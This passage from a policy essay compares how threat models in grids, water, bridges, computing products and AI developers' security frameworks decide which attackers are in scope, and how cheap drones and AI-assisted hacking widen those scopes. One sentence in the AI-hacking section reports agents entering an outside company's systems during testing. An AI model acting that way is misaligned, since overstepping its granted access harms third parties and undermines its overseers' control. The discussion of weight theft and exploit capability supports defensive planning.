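Strong ties can help a structure bridge a small gap, but after a large failure they may let the falling part drag down the rest. The designers of Canada's Confederation Bridge, which opened in 1997, gave it joints that would let a failed section drop away from its neighbours. In 2024 engineers from the Polytechnic University of Valencia reported in *Nature* on a full-size building that combined strong connections with planned separation. It stood after they removed two columns, and when they removed more, it separated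 along a planned line so that only part of it fell.

### Consequences, past attacks and who pays

Within each sector, where the line falls depends mostly on the consequences of failure. American grid rules single out substations that could start a cascading failure, bridge owners look first at crossings that are hard to replace, and the Eurocode sets stricter requirements for a tall hotel than for a barn. Cost explains much of the rest. Congress can apply the water rule to a town of 4,000 because an assessment is cheap, while Germany requires protective measures, which cost more, and so sets its threshold about 150 times higher.

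Consequences explain the differences between sectors much less well. Contaminated water could kill more people than many blackouts, but a water utility has no minimum level of protection to meet, while the owner of a critical substation must carry out a security plan. The attacks in Moore County and Berlin cut off nearly the same number of customers for nearly the same time, but the American substations remain outside the federal standard, while the Berlin grid will probably come under the German act.

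Past attacks explain when governments acted. The United States had no mandatory standard until after the Metcalf shooting, though losing the substation would have been just as serious before it. Congress and highway officials turned to waterworks and bridges after September 11, although the attackers had struck neither. Germany is a partial exception, since its bill came before the Berlin fire. An attack doesn't always change what owners must protect against, though. Metcalf led to the CIP-014 standard even though no customers lost power, while a later U.S. attack that left 45,000 customers without power for days changed only how owners do their studies.

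Money and legal authority help explain that. A transmission company can usually recover the cost of an approved wall from customers across a wide area, while a small water utility has to raise local bills. Requiring robustness in buildings is politically easier because the cost is spread in small shares across every new building. Congressional Research Service analysts listed cost recovery, and the choice between hardening sites and recovering quickly, among the questions that CIP-014 still left open in 2018. The people who live with the damage rarely have much say in either question. The table shows how far the decision has moved from a public body towards the owner in each case.

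| Sector | Attacker in scope | Damage to prevent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| American substations that meet the CIP-014 test | Whoever the owner's evaluation identifies | Instability, separation or cascading failure across an interconnection | FERC and NERC set the test; the owner chooses the attacker, with outside review |
| American substations below the test | None under the federal standard | Long local blackouts, if the owner or state chooses | The utility and its state regulator |
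| German critical facilities | Saboteurs and terrorists, with no stated capability | Serious shortages or danger to the public | Parliament and government set the threshold; the operator chooses the measures |
| American water systems serving more than 3,300 people | "Malevolent acts", with no stated capability | Loss of safe water, with no required minimum | The utility |
| Important American bridges | A threat whose size and location the owner sets | Deaths, collapse and long closures | The owner, usually a state or a toll authority |
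| Ordinary buildings | None | Collapse out of proportion to the first damage | Code committees and local authorities |
| Buildings with blast protection | An explosion specified for the project | Deaths, injuries and structural failure | The owner or government client |

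## Which attackers computing systems are built to resist

Unlike most owners of bridges and substations, makers of bank cards, passport chips and firewalls often have an official description of the attacker they should resist, and it includes a points system.

### A score for the effort of an attack

Governments use an international standard called the Common Criteria to certify the security of computing products. A maker chooses the grade of attacker its product should resist, and an independent laboratory then looks for ways to break the product. The evaluation method in Common Criteria (2022) scores each attack by adding points for five things the attacker needs.

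| What the attacker needs | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day or less) | 19 (more than six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (none) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public information) | 11 (secrets known to a few people) |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds of custom-made equipment) |

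An attack that totals up to 9 points is rated "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate" and 20 to 24 "high". Anything higher is "beyond high" and out of scope even for the top grade. A product fails if the laboratory finds a working attack at or below the grade its maker chose.

The standard's example is a terminal that asks for a number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a simple sequence, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal's locking feature limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour, so finding the right one takes about 42 hours on average. The attack scores 1 point for time and none for expertise, knowledge or equipment. The standard gives a total of 1, which treats access as unlimited. It also describes the access as "easy", which would add another point, but the terminal fails with either total.

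Suppose a harder attack takes two months (7 points), one expert (6), documents that the maker shares under a confidentiality agreement (3), a few dozen samples (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 24, so a product that claims the top grade fails. If the maker had kept those documents within a few of its own teams, they would count for 7 points instead of 3, for a total of 28. The same flaw would then be acceptable, even though part of the score depends on secrecy that a single leak can destroy.

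The point total excludes the attacker's motivation because evaluators can seldom turn it into a probability of attack. Motivation matters earlier, when the maker decides which grade to aim for. The Common Criteria also state that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and that several weaknesses may be easier to exploit together than their separate scores suggest.

A certificate provides little evidence of how well a product resists attackers well above the chosen grade. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the country's certification body, explains that evaluators checking a product against basic attackers don't consider attacks that need moderate ability or more. They only have to report remaining flaws one grade above the target. If no flaw is reported at a higher grade, evaluators may not have looked for one.

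The European version for bank cards and similar chips scores the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, assumes that the inventor writes full instructions and a different attacker follows them. Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of extracting a secret key from a secure chip. Inventing the attack takes an expert up to a month and scores 17 points, while repeating it takes a less skilled person up to a day and scores 9. The total of 26 counts as moderate on the European scale, which has higher thresholds.

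Adding the score for devising an attack to the score for repeating it suits a bank that is worried about the first theft, but attackers who come after the inventor face only the difficulty of repeating it. ENISA also notes that if every card holds the same master key, an attacker who extracts it from one card has nothing left to do on the others, so repeating the attack scores no points.

### Four levels for industrial controls

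A city pumping station is more likely to use ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems that defines security levels by the threat they address. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems. Level 4 covers attackers with the same means and knowledge, but with extensive resources and strong motivation.

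Owners divide a plant into zones and choose a target level for each. A utility might choose level 2 for the computers that read customers' meters and level 3 for those that control chemical dosing. Suppliers state which level their equipment can support. The owner then checks which level the finished system achieves, because a capable controller may fall short if it is configured carelessly.

IEC 62443 defines its security levels by attackers' capability, but sellers often match them to types of attacker. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* puts hackers at level 2, "hacktivists" and terrorists at level 3, and nation states at level 4. A buyer could conclude that level 4 equipment will stop any government, though meeting the definition of level 4 doesn't guarantee that.

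Few American rules refer to this standard or others like it. In *Beyond the IT Checklist*, Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026) examined federal policies on critical infrastructure and found 46 that require physical systems to keep working during an attack. Of these, 28 rely on general office-computing standards and only 12 on engineering standards such as ISA/IEC 62443. They classified the policies themselves, and their sample leans towards defence policy, so the proportions are approximate. The choice of standard matters because office and physical systems fail differently. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords protects an office, but it can keep an operator from reaching the controls in an emergency.

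### Five levels for AI model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines what it would take to prevent their theft. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a stolen copy would cost less than a cent per thousand word fragments. At least one leading model had already leaked and could not be recovered.

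RAND sorted attacks by the resources behind them, and defined five security levels to match.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
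| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The same government can appear at level 4 or level 5 on RAND's scale, depending on how badly it wants the weights. This makes the scale more useful than a single "nation state" category. RAND's level 4 has little in common with the industrial standard's level 4 besides the name.

The RAND study covers 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. Experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each kind of attacker. RAND interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on only some of the methods, and averaged their answers. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, not measured rates of success.

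RAND focused on model weights partly because they are easier to protect than other secrets. The largest models take up terabytes, so a defender can limit how fast data leaves the building. Copying two terabytes takes less than two days at 100 megabits a second, but about six months at one megabit a second. An engineer can remember a model's design, which makes it harder to protect. RAND's follow-up on this kind of knowledge, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

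The 2024 study doesn't cover sabotage, misuse by paying customers, or models whose weights are already public. According to the study, no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and doing so would probably require government help. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write requirements for that level, and aims for protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

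### Boundaries that makers publish

Makers of ordinary software seldom use a points system. Many instead publish a list of attacks they won't treat as flaws, so researchers know what to report and customers know what to expect.

Google's Chrome browser is typical in excluding attackers who have already logged in to the computer as its user, or who can run programs with that user's permissions, according to the security FAQ of Chromium, the project behind Chrome. The developers argue that no application can defend itself against such an attacker, who could alter the browser or record every key the user presses. Claiming to resist these attacks would mislead people, and working on them would leave less time for defending against malicious websites, whose attacks the browser can stop.

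Under its Windows policy, Microsoft normally issues a security update when a sufficiently serious flaw breaks a "security boundary", a division that Microsoft promises to defend. One such boundary separates users from each other. Microsoft does not count the division between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, because it treats administrators as already trusted.

Attackers can still benefit from crossing a boundary that the maker doesn't defend. In 2024 the security company Avast reported that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used a Windows flaw to get from administrator to kernel access, which let it switch off security software. Microsoft fixed the flaw even though it was out of scope. Its policy allows such fixes at its discretion, so customers may get one but can't count on it.

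A published threat model can also be wrong about what an attacker within its scope can do. *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries* (2021) checked a list of rules describing what an attacker could do to internet e-mail and found two flaws. Such a list can miss an attack or include one that wouldn't work, and either mistake distorts the estimate of risk.

### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

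Some cloud customers don't want the cloud company's staff to be able to read their data. For them, Intel and AMD sell processors that keep a protected area of memory encrypted while programs use it. The processor also produces an attestation, a signed statement that lets customers check remotely that the protection is on. The industry calls this confidential computing.

In autumn 2025, two groups of academics published three ways to defeat confidential computing with physical access to a server. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, needed about $50 of parts and worked against both Intel's and AMD's products on servers with an older type of memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, cost about $1,000 and extracted an Intel signing key that could let an attacker pass off an unprotected computer as a protected one. TEE.fail, from a team that overlapped with WireTap's,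 extended such attacks to newer memory and to AMD for a similar price. An attacker could also use its false attestations to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind were outside their threat models, and AMD said it planned no fix. Intel's earlier design had stronger safeguards against memory tampering but could protect only a small area, often 128 megabytes. Intel dropped some of those safeguards on servers so that it could protect hundreds of gigabytes at an acceptable speed. Most customers wanted the larger area, and cloud companies were supposed to keep intruders out with guards and cameras.

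Nobody seems to have surveyed customers to find out whether they had understood this. AMD had published its exclusion before the attacks, so a careful reader could have found it. But a 2022 technical paper from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that includes both makers, put "basic" physical attacks in scope, including spying on the connection between processor and memory. The product's main attraction was also protection from the cloud operator, whose staff can open the server, so a customer could reasonably have made the mistake of thinking it protected against a technician with $50 of parts.

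Some customers had clearly made the wrong assumption about physical access. WireTap showed that an attack could expose confidential data on Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that relied on Intel's protection. Strangers own the computers in such networks, so the person with physical access may be the attacker. A bank that rents servers in a guarded building faces much less risk from physical attacks.

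Other designers include physical attackers. OpenPRoT is an open-source project for the chips that check a computer's software as it starts, and its *Threat Model* covers experts with physical access and custom-made equipment. Protection against such attackers is easier to promise for one small chip than for hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

### Mickens's two adversaries

The computer scientist James Mickens thought most of these distinctions were a waste of time. In a humorous essay, *This World of Ours* (2014), he divided all adversaries into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and everyone else. He argued that a good password and some caution with e-mail will probably protect you from anyone except the Mossad, which nothing will stop. He was mocking security researchers who design elaborate defences against improbable attackers and then expect ordinary people to use them.

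This is sound advice for most people, because they face criminals who attack in bulk and move on, and every extra precaution takes time. Its weakness is the claim that nothing helps against the stronger adversary.

In 2019 Google studied how well extra login checks protected accounts, including against hackers for hire who chose their victims individually. Codes sent by text message stopped 76 per cent of these targeted attacks, and prompts on the user's phone stopped 90 per cent. Nobody in the study who used only a security key, a small device that confirms the login, lost an account to targeted phishing. Google estimated that about one user in a million faced this kind of attacker. The study covered only stolen logins, but it found that a device that costs perhaps $30 worked against attackers whom Mickens's scheme doesn't describe.

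Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, is designed to resist attackers closer to the Mossad's end of the scale. Apple offers it for the few people, such as journalists and dissidents, whom governments may target with commercial spyware. It blocks most types of message attachment, some web features and other functions that attackers have exploited. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described two attacks with Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO sells to governments. The lab found signs that Lockdown Mode had blocked one, and Apple's engineers believed it would have blocked the other.

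These cases refute Mickens only in part. An agency that fails to break into a phone can bug a room, bribe a colleague or arrest the owner. But agencies have limited budgets and many targets, and wouldn't spend a billion dollars on most of them. RAND's distinction between ordinary and top-priority state operations describes this better than a model with a single adversary who always wins.

The stronger modes also give software an advantage over a bridge, which has to resist the same attackers for everyone who crosses it. Apple can ship the same phone to everyone and let a few owners give up some convenience for protection against more attackers.

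### What AI developers promise to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the security of its weights.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gives the most explicit list of attackers. Its ASL-3 standard applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that handle the weights. The standard is close to level 3 in RAND's terms.

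Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected the model to add little to the harm they could already do. That is a good argument about weapons, since a state with its own laboratories needs little help from a chatbot. It is weaker if the state wants the weights for something else, such as speeding up its own AI research, or if the stolen copy later leaks to people who do need the help. The gap for insiders is also large, because the employees left out are those with access to the most critical systems.

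In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. To explain why some protections are beyond a single company, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that level 5 was not yet possible.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Level 2 is meant to stop a skilled individual with $10,000, so organised criminals are out of scope for some models that the company considers dangerous. The company says it doesn't go further because heavy security slows research, and because one company's precautions do little good if thieves can take an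 equally capable model from a competitor. The second reason is true, but every developer can use it to justify waiting for the others to act.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists controls rather than attackers. For models with "high" capability, it requires measures such as restricted access, several layers of defence and outside audits. It also requires OpenAI to maintain a threat model for its weights but doesn't list the attackers in that threat model, so outsiders can't tell whether a foreign intelligence agency is in scope. OpenAI hasn't defined sufficient controls for the next capability level, "critical", and has committed to halting development until it does.

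All three scopes concern theft. Misuse by customers is a separate problem, which developers address with training, filters and monitoring. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can switch to models with public weights. He would put more effort into limiting the resulting harm.

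### Sabotage by rival states

A state that fears a competitor's AI might prefer to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical strikes on data centres. They thought this threat could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does.

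A report by the consultancy Gladstone AI in the same year claimed that sabotage would be cheap. It described one attack that would cost about $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. The public version responsibly leaves out the details, but this means readers cannot check the estimate.

The strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf in March 2026 prove that a state will attack data centres in wartime. They are much weaker evidence that a state would attack an AI developer in peacetime, in a country that could retaliate. Sabotage also works only if the rival can find the right buildings and the developer can't move the work elsewhere. Still, the possibility of sabotage exposes a gap in the published frameworks. A developer could protect its weights to RAND's highest security level and still lose its data centre to a fire in the electrical transformers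 outside. It has to plan for recovery from such a loss, as other owners do, and keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

### Where software differs from civil works

Much of the reasoning about physical security also applies to computers. In both fields, an attacker's capability is a better guide to what to defend against than their identity, insiders can defeat defences aimed at outsiders, and a threat model's scope is useful only if the people who depend on it know what it excludes. The economics differ, however, because an attacker can copy a successful software attack.

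Suppose, using invented figures, that raiding a pumping station costs $50,000 in people and equipment. Raiding a thousand stations would cost $50 million, and the police would intervene long before the last raid. Now suppose all thousand stations use the same control software, and finding a way into it costs $1 million, plus $100 for each station attacked. The attacker can reach every station for $1.1 million, or $1,100 each. A design that is adequate for one station, because nobody would spend $1 million to stop one set of pumps, is therefore inadequate when a thousand stations share the software.

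Boebert (2025) points out in *Paths Not Taken* that network attackers can act anonymously from far away, keep trying and learn from each attempt. A foreign hacker can soon try again after the kind of failure that might send a burglar to prison. Identical software also fails in the same way everywhere, so a second station running the same software gives no protection against an attack that works on the first.

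Presentation slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, draw a similar contrast between bank cards and connected devices. For connected devices, remote attacks matter much more than physical ones, and the slides call the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". Makers of these devices can therefore usually, and reasonably, leave out physical attackers and concentrate on remote ones. The exception is a physical attack on one device that reveals a secret shared by many, like ENISA's master key. WireTap came close to this, since an attacker could use a key taken from one server in a laboratory to deceive customers anywhere.

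Copying also helps defenders, because one repair can be installed at every station. If the maker of the pump software spends $500,000 on a repair and each station spends $200 to install it, protecting all thousand stations costs $700 each. Strengthening a concrete wall at every station would cost more. A maker with many customers can justify resisting much stronger attackers than any one customer could afford to resist, and can widen the scope after the product is sold. The Common Criteria's rules for combined products reflect this by requiring evaluators to re-examine an old flaw if new technology has made it much easier to exploit. Rescorla judges that AI tools now favour attackers in this way.

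Patching is riskier and more disruptive where software controls machinery. Jablonski and colleagues cite a case in which faulty patches for an industrial control product let attackers bypass its login and forced operators into unplanned shutdowns. A water utility can't restart its pumps whenever a supplier publishes an update, so it may run software with known flaws for months. Patches also only prevent future attacks, and can't undo the theft of model weights or deaths from contaminated water.

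For machinery that could hurt people, Jablonski and colleagues recommend protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a mechanical interlock that physically prevents a dangerous setting. If a pumping station's valve can't open far enough to overdose the water, a remote attacker can't change that limit. An attacker would have to go there with tools, and the fence, the alarm and the police could then help stop them.

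## When strong capabilities reach weaker attackers

Capability spread occurs when capabilities once held only by strong attackers become available to weak ones. It can make a once-sound threat-model scope wrong even if the fence, the pumps and the software have not changed. For example, a mechanical stop on a valve can work for as long as the valve does, but the list of attackers it was meant to block may go out of date much sooner.

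Suppose five groups could carry out a certain attack on the city's pump hall, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying it there in any year. The yearly likelihood of an attempt is about 0.0005, far below the barrier's break-even probability of 0.008, so the utility is right not to build it. Ten years later, somebody starts selling the necessary equipment cheaply, and 500 groups can carry out the attack. If each is as likely to try as the first five were, the yearly likelihood is about 0.05, and the barrier would save about six times its cost. The barrier became worth building when the number of groups passed 80.

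If a utility's scope includes criminals but excludes foreign states, managers may not notice that criminals can now do what only states could do before. A scope that specifies four outsiders with hand tools still accurately describes what the station resists, but the reason for limiting the scope to hand tools may no longer hold.

### How a skilled attack becomes a product

Attack commodification means packaging a skilled attack so that unskilled people can use it. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (Allodi and Etalle, 2017) contrasts commodified attacks, which people buy or borrow ready-made, with tailored ones, which an attacker must design or adapt for a particular target.

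A few packaged attacks caused most of the damage in the research that Allodi and Etalle reviewed. Criminals sold kits that typically contained three or four exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and these kits were used in millions of attacks. Attackers kept using the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. Sellers update a kit when it stops working on enough victims, so a utility's risk depends partly on how quickly everyone else fixes their computers. These figures are about ten years old, and the market may move at a different speed today.

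Attacks on industrial controls were much rarer, and Allodi and Etalle offer a small model to explain why. An intruder first breaks into ordinary office computers, where a ready-made attack will do. Causing physical damage then takes weeks or months of studying the control network. This further work is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − α) × V × e^(−δt) > C

where V is the value of the whole attack to the attacker, α is the share of that value already gained from the office computers, p is the chance of completing the further work, t is how long it takes, δ is how fast the prize loses value with delay, and C is the cost.

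Suppose V is $1 million, α is 0.2, p is 0.8 and C is $200,000. With no delay, the further work would be worth $640,000. But a gang that needs money soon may value the prize 55 per cent less with each month that passes. If the work takes two months, the prize is worth only about $129,000 to the gang. That is less than C, so the gang stops at the office computers and demands a ransom. A government that can wait carries on. If a packaged tool cut the work to two weeks, the prize would be worth about $429,000 to the gang, which would then carry on too.

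Allodi and Etalle conclude that a new flaw in industrial controls adds little to the overall risk, because most attackers can't exploit it "unless commodified". For equipment that will stay in place for thirty years, the chance that someone eventually packages an exploit for others to use may matter more than most attackers' inability to build one. The conclusion comes from what they call a toy model, and nobody has measured how patient real gangs are.

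### Drones over nuclear plants

Flying a camera or a small load over a fence once took a pilot and an aircraft, but now anyone can buy a drone that will do it. The federal appeals court that let the NRC leave aircraft out of its threat model relied partly on how closely federal agencies watch the sky. That reason is much weaker when somebody can launch a drone from a nearby field.

At least one person seems to have prepared a drone to attack the American grid. It crashed near a substation in Pennsylvania in 2020. CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped* describes it as the first known drone configured to target US energy infrastructure.

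Nuclear plants have reported many more drones but have not learned who flew them. *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026) counts 67 reports, from 28 sites in 17 states, among the records the NRC released in October 2026, which cover February 2024 to March 2026. On 6 January 2025, security staff at River Bend in Louisiana saw about five drones roughly 100 feet above the reactor building and lost sight of them four minutes later. The Surry plant in Virginia had five incidents in December 2024, one involving at least eight drones.

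The records don't show that anybody was planning an attack. None identifies an operator, and every entry is marked "Closed Unresolved". Most of the sightings were after dark, when people can mistake an aeroplane for a drone. Some in the NRC table were also distant or doubtful, such as drones two or three miles from the Clinton plant in Illinois, and one at Three Mile Island that a contract worker reported but neither site security nor the state police could find. Others have better evidence, such as one of the Surry incidents, in which the control tower at a nearby military base confirmed a drone on radar.

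The reports also came in a burst rather than rising steadily. Plants filed 33 of the 67 in under eight weeks, between 3 December 2024 and 24 January 2025. That is more than four a week, compared with between one and two a month in the rest of the period. The peak came during a national wave of sightings, when many people were watching the sky. The War Zone's *Nuclear Power Plants Report Massive Uptick In Drone Sightings* shows the plants' total for 2024 rising from 15 on 10 December to 26 a week later. The White House later said there was no evidence of a national security threat in the sightings over New Jersey, where the wave was strongest. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because the NRC made reporting compulsory only in 2024.

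The records are better evidence about the defenders than about the drones' operators. Drones flew over some of the most heavily guarded civilian sites in the country, and nobody established who was flying them. In some cases, plant staff couldn't reach the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to report the flight.

The NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020) cites a classified study by Sandia National Laboratories, which found no serious weakness that an attacker could exploit with a commercial drone to release radiation or steal nuclear material. The study also found that drone surveillance would add nothing new, because the threat definition already assumes attackers have inside information.

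But the NRC limited its reassurance to "currently available" drones, and the models on sale have changed since 2020. NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2025) drops the finding without giving a reason. It points instead to the plants' sturdy construction and to staff who continuously check whether the threat definition is still adequate. The public can't tell whether the old conclusion covers new drones, though the omission doesn't prove that the NRC has found a weakness.

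### Who may stop a drone

A nuclear plant's guards have no legal authority to bring down a drone. American law generally treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, and jamming its signals may break communications law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018 and has since extended similar powers to state and local police and prison officers who complete federal training. These officers must take a two-week residential course before they can bring down a drone. By 1 July 2026, the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies.

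The River Bend drones were out of sight within four minutes, so the police could have stopped them only if trained officers had already been at the plant with approved equipment. The rules allow standing plans of up to a year for places like this, but 61 officers can't cover many sites. In November 2026, federal agencies agreed to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026).

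Private owners cannot always be sure that even detecting a drone is legal. In *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) object that although the new federal rule clearly permits radar and cameras, it leaves doubt about receivers that pick up a drone's radio signals. The FAA has proposed letting owners apply for flight restrictions over their sites if they can receive the identification signal that drones are supposed to broadcast. An attacker is unlikely to broadcast this signal, but a restriction would still help guards because fewer of the remaining drones would belong to careless hobbyists.

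The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would let trained security staff at nuclear plants, key substations and other high-risk sites bring down threatening drones. A French law passed in August 2026 already lets approved operators jam or shoot down drones near designated sites, and Poland has given similar powers to security units at energy sites, according to Rugamer, Marchandon and colleagues (2026), in *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones*. But falling drones can injure people, and sources at two transmission companies in eastern Europe said operators may hesitate to bring them down until they know who would be liable.

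Legal power doesn't make protection affordable either. E.ON operates about 2,720 substations in Germany. Counter-drone systems for all of them would cost about €544 million a year at a hypothetical €200,000 per site. E.ON's chief executive says operators must assume that some attacks will succeed, which is sensible for a company with so many replaceable sites.

### AI-assisted hacking

Attack programs can spread more easily than drones because a criminal can copy a program for almost nothing, while each drone has to be built. AI models could speed up the spread of hacking by supplying skill along with the tools. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could secure important software. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the model's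 abilities could "reshape cybersecurity", and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared large-scale attacks that year.

The software developer Simon Willison supported the decision because it gave the industry time to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) noted that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

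A company has a commercial reason to describe its product as powerful, so outside assessments deserve more weight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But the tests couldn't establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported in the technology publication Digit. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes significant advances in both finding and exploiting flaws.

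Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, compiled the public evidence in June and reached a more cautious conclusion. They found a large, real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. They could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, because spending on the search had also surged, and more searching would probably have turned up more flaws even with an older model.

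The difference between finding flaws and writing exploits matters to the owner of a pumping station. When somebody finds a flaw, the software's maker can repair it before an attacker uses it. A working exploit helps attackers more, because many of them are held back by lacking the skill to write one. If Epoch AI is right, the clearest improvement was in exploit writing, the skill whose spread would worry owners most.

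Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. But a few weeks without one are weak evidence, because criminals need time to turn a new ability into a product.

More than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. These counts don't measure the damage, since a handful of exploits can account for most attacks.

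Project Glasswing's head start was also short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Nine weeks may be enough for a browser maker to fix a flaw and send the fix to its users, but a water utility may have to wait months to install one. If the trend held, other models would have matched Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws by about November, whatever Anthropic did.

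An AI system can itself be an adversary that its owner had not listed in the threat model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes AI agents that entered an outside company's systems while they were being tested.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Knowing how to do something isn't always enough to do it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

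The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because only about nine people finished the core tasks and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Developers had also released much stronger models by December 2026.

The trial suggests that capability spreads more slowly when an attack requires hands-on skill. An exploit runs the same way whoever starts it, and a modern drone does much of the flying itself, but a beginner with perfect instructions can still spoil an experiment. Designers should therefore expect software threats to spread fastest and recheck their assumptions about those threats most often.

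### Ways to revise a scope

Many civil works last longer than anyone can forecast attackers' capabilities. The NRC's first threat definition for reactors had been in force for 17 years before the agency added vehicle bombs in 1994, and a bridge or dam may stand for a century.

Periodic review is the cheapest remedy. American water utilities must review their risk assessments at least every five years. If a new capability becomes common at a random moment, a utility that reviews every five years will take two and a half years on average to consider it. If a barrier then takes three years to fund and build, the utility is exposed for five and a half years on average and eight at worst. That delay may be tolerable for a wall with a sixty-year life, but it is far too long for software.

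Lawmakers can force a review by setting an expiry date. The powers in the Senate's drone bill would end on 30 September 2031 unless Congress renewed them. But if Congress failed to act, guards would lose the powers even if drones had become more dangerous. When a threat is growing, it is safer to keep the existing protection until somebody decides to remove it.

A trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that requires revising the threat model as soon as it happens. The revision doesn't have to wait for the next review, though construction still takes years. Too often the trigger has been a successful attack. Better triggers would be the first sale of a packaged tool, a fall in the price of some equipment below a set figure, or a test in which novices succeed at something that used to take experts.

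The drone records show how easily a regulator could choose the wrong trigger for a revision. A rule based on sightings doubling would have forced a revision in December 2024, when many people may have been reporting ordinary aircraft. A rule based on the first drone modified to attack the grid would have forced one in 2020. The NRC could also commit to repeating the Sandia study whenever commercial drones can carry more than the study assumed. Small utilities can't watch for such events, so a national agency should do it for all of them.

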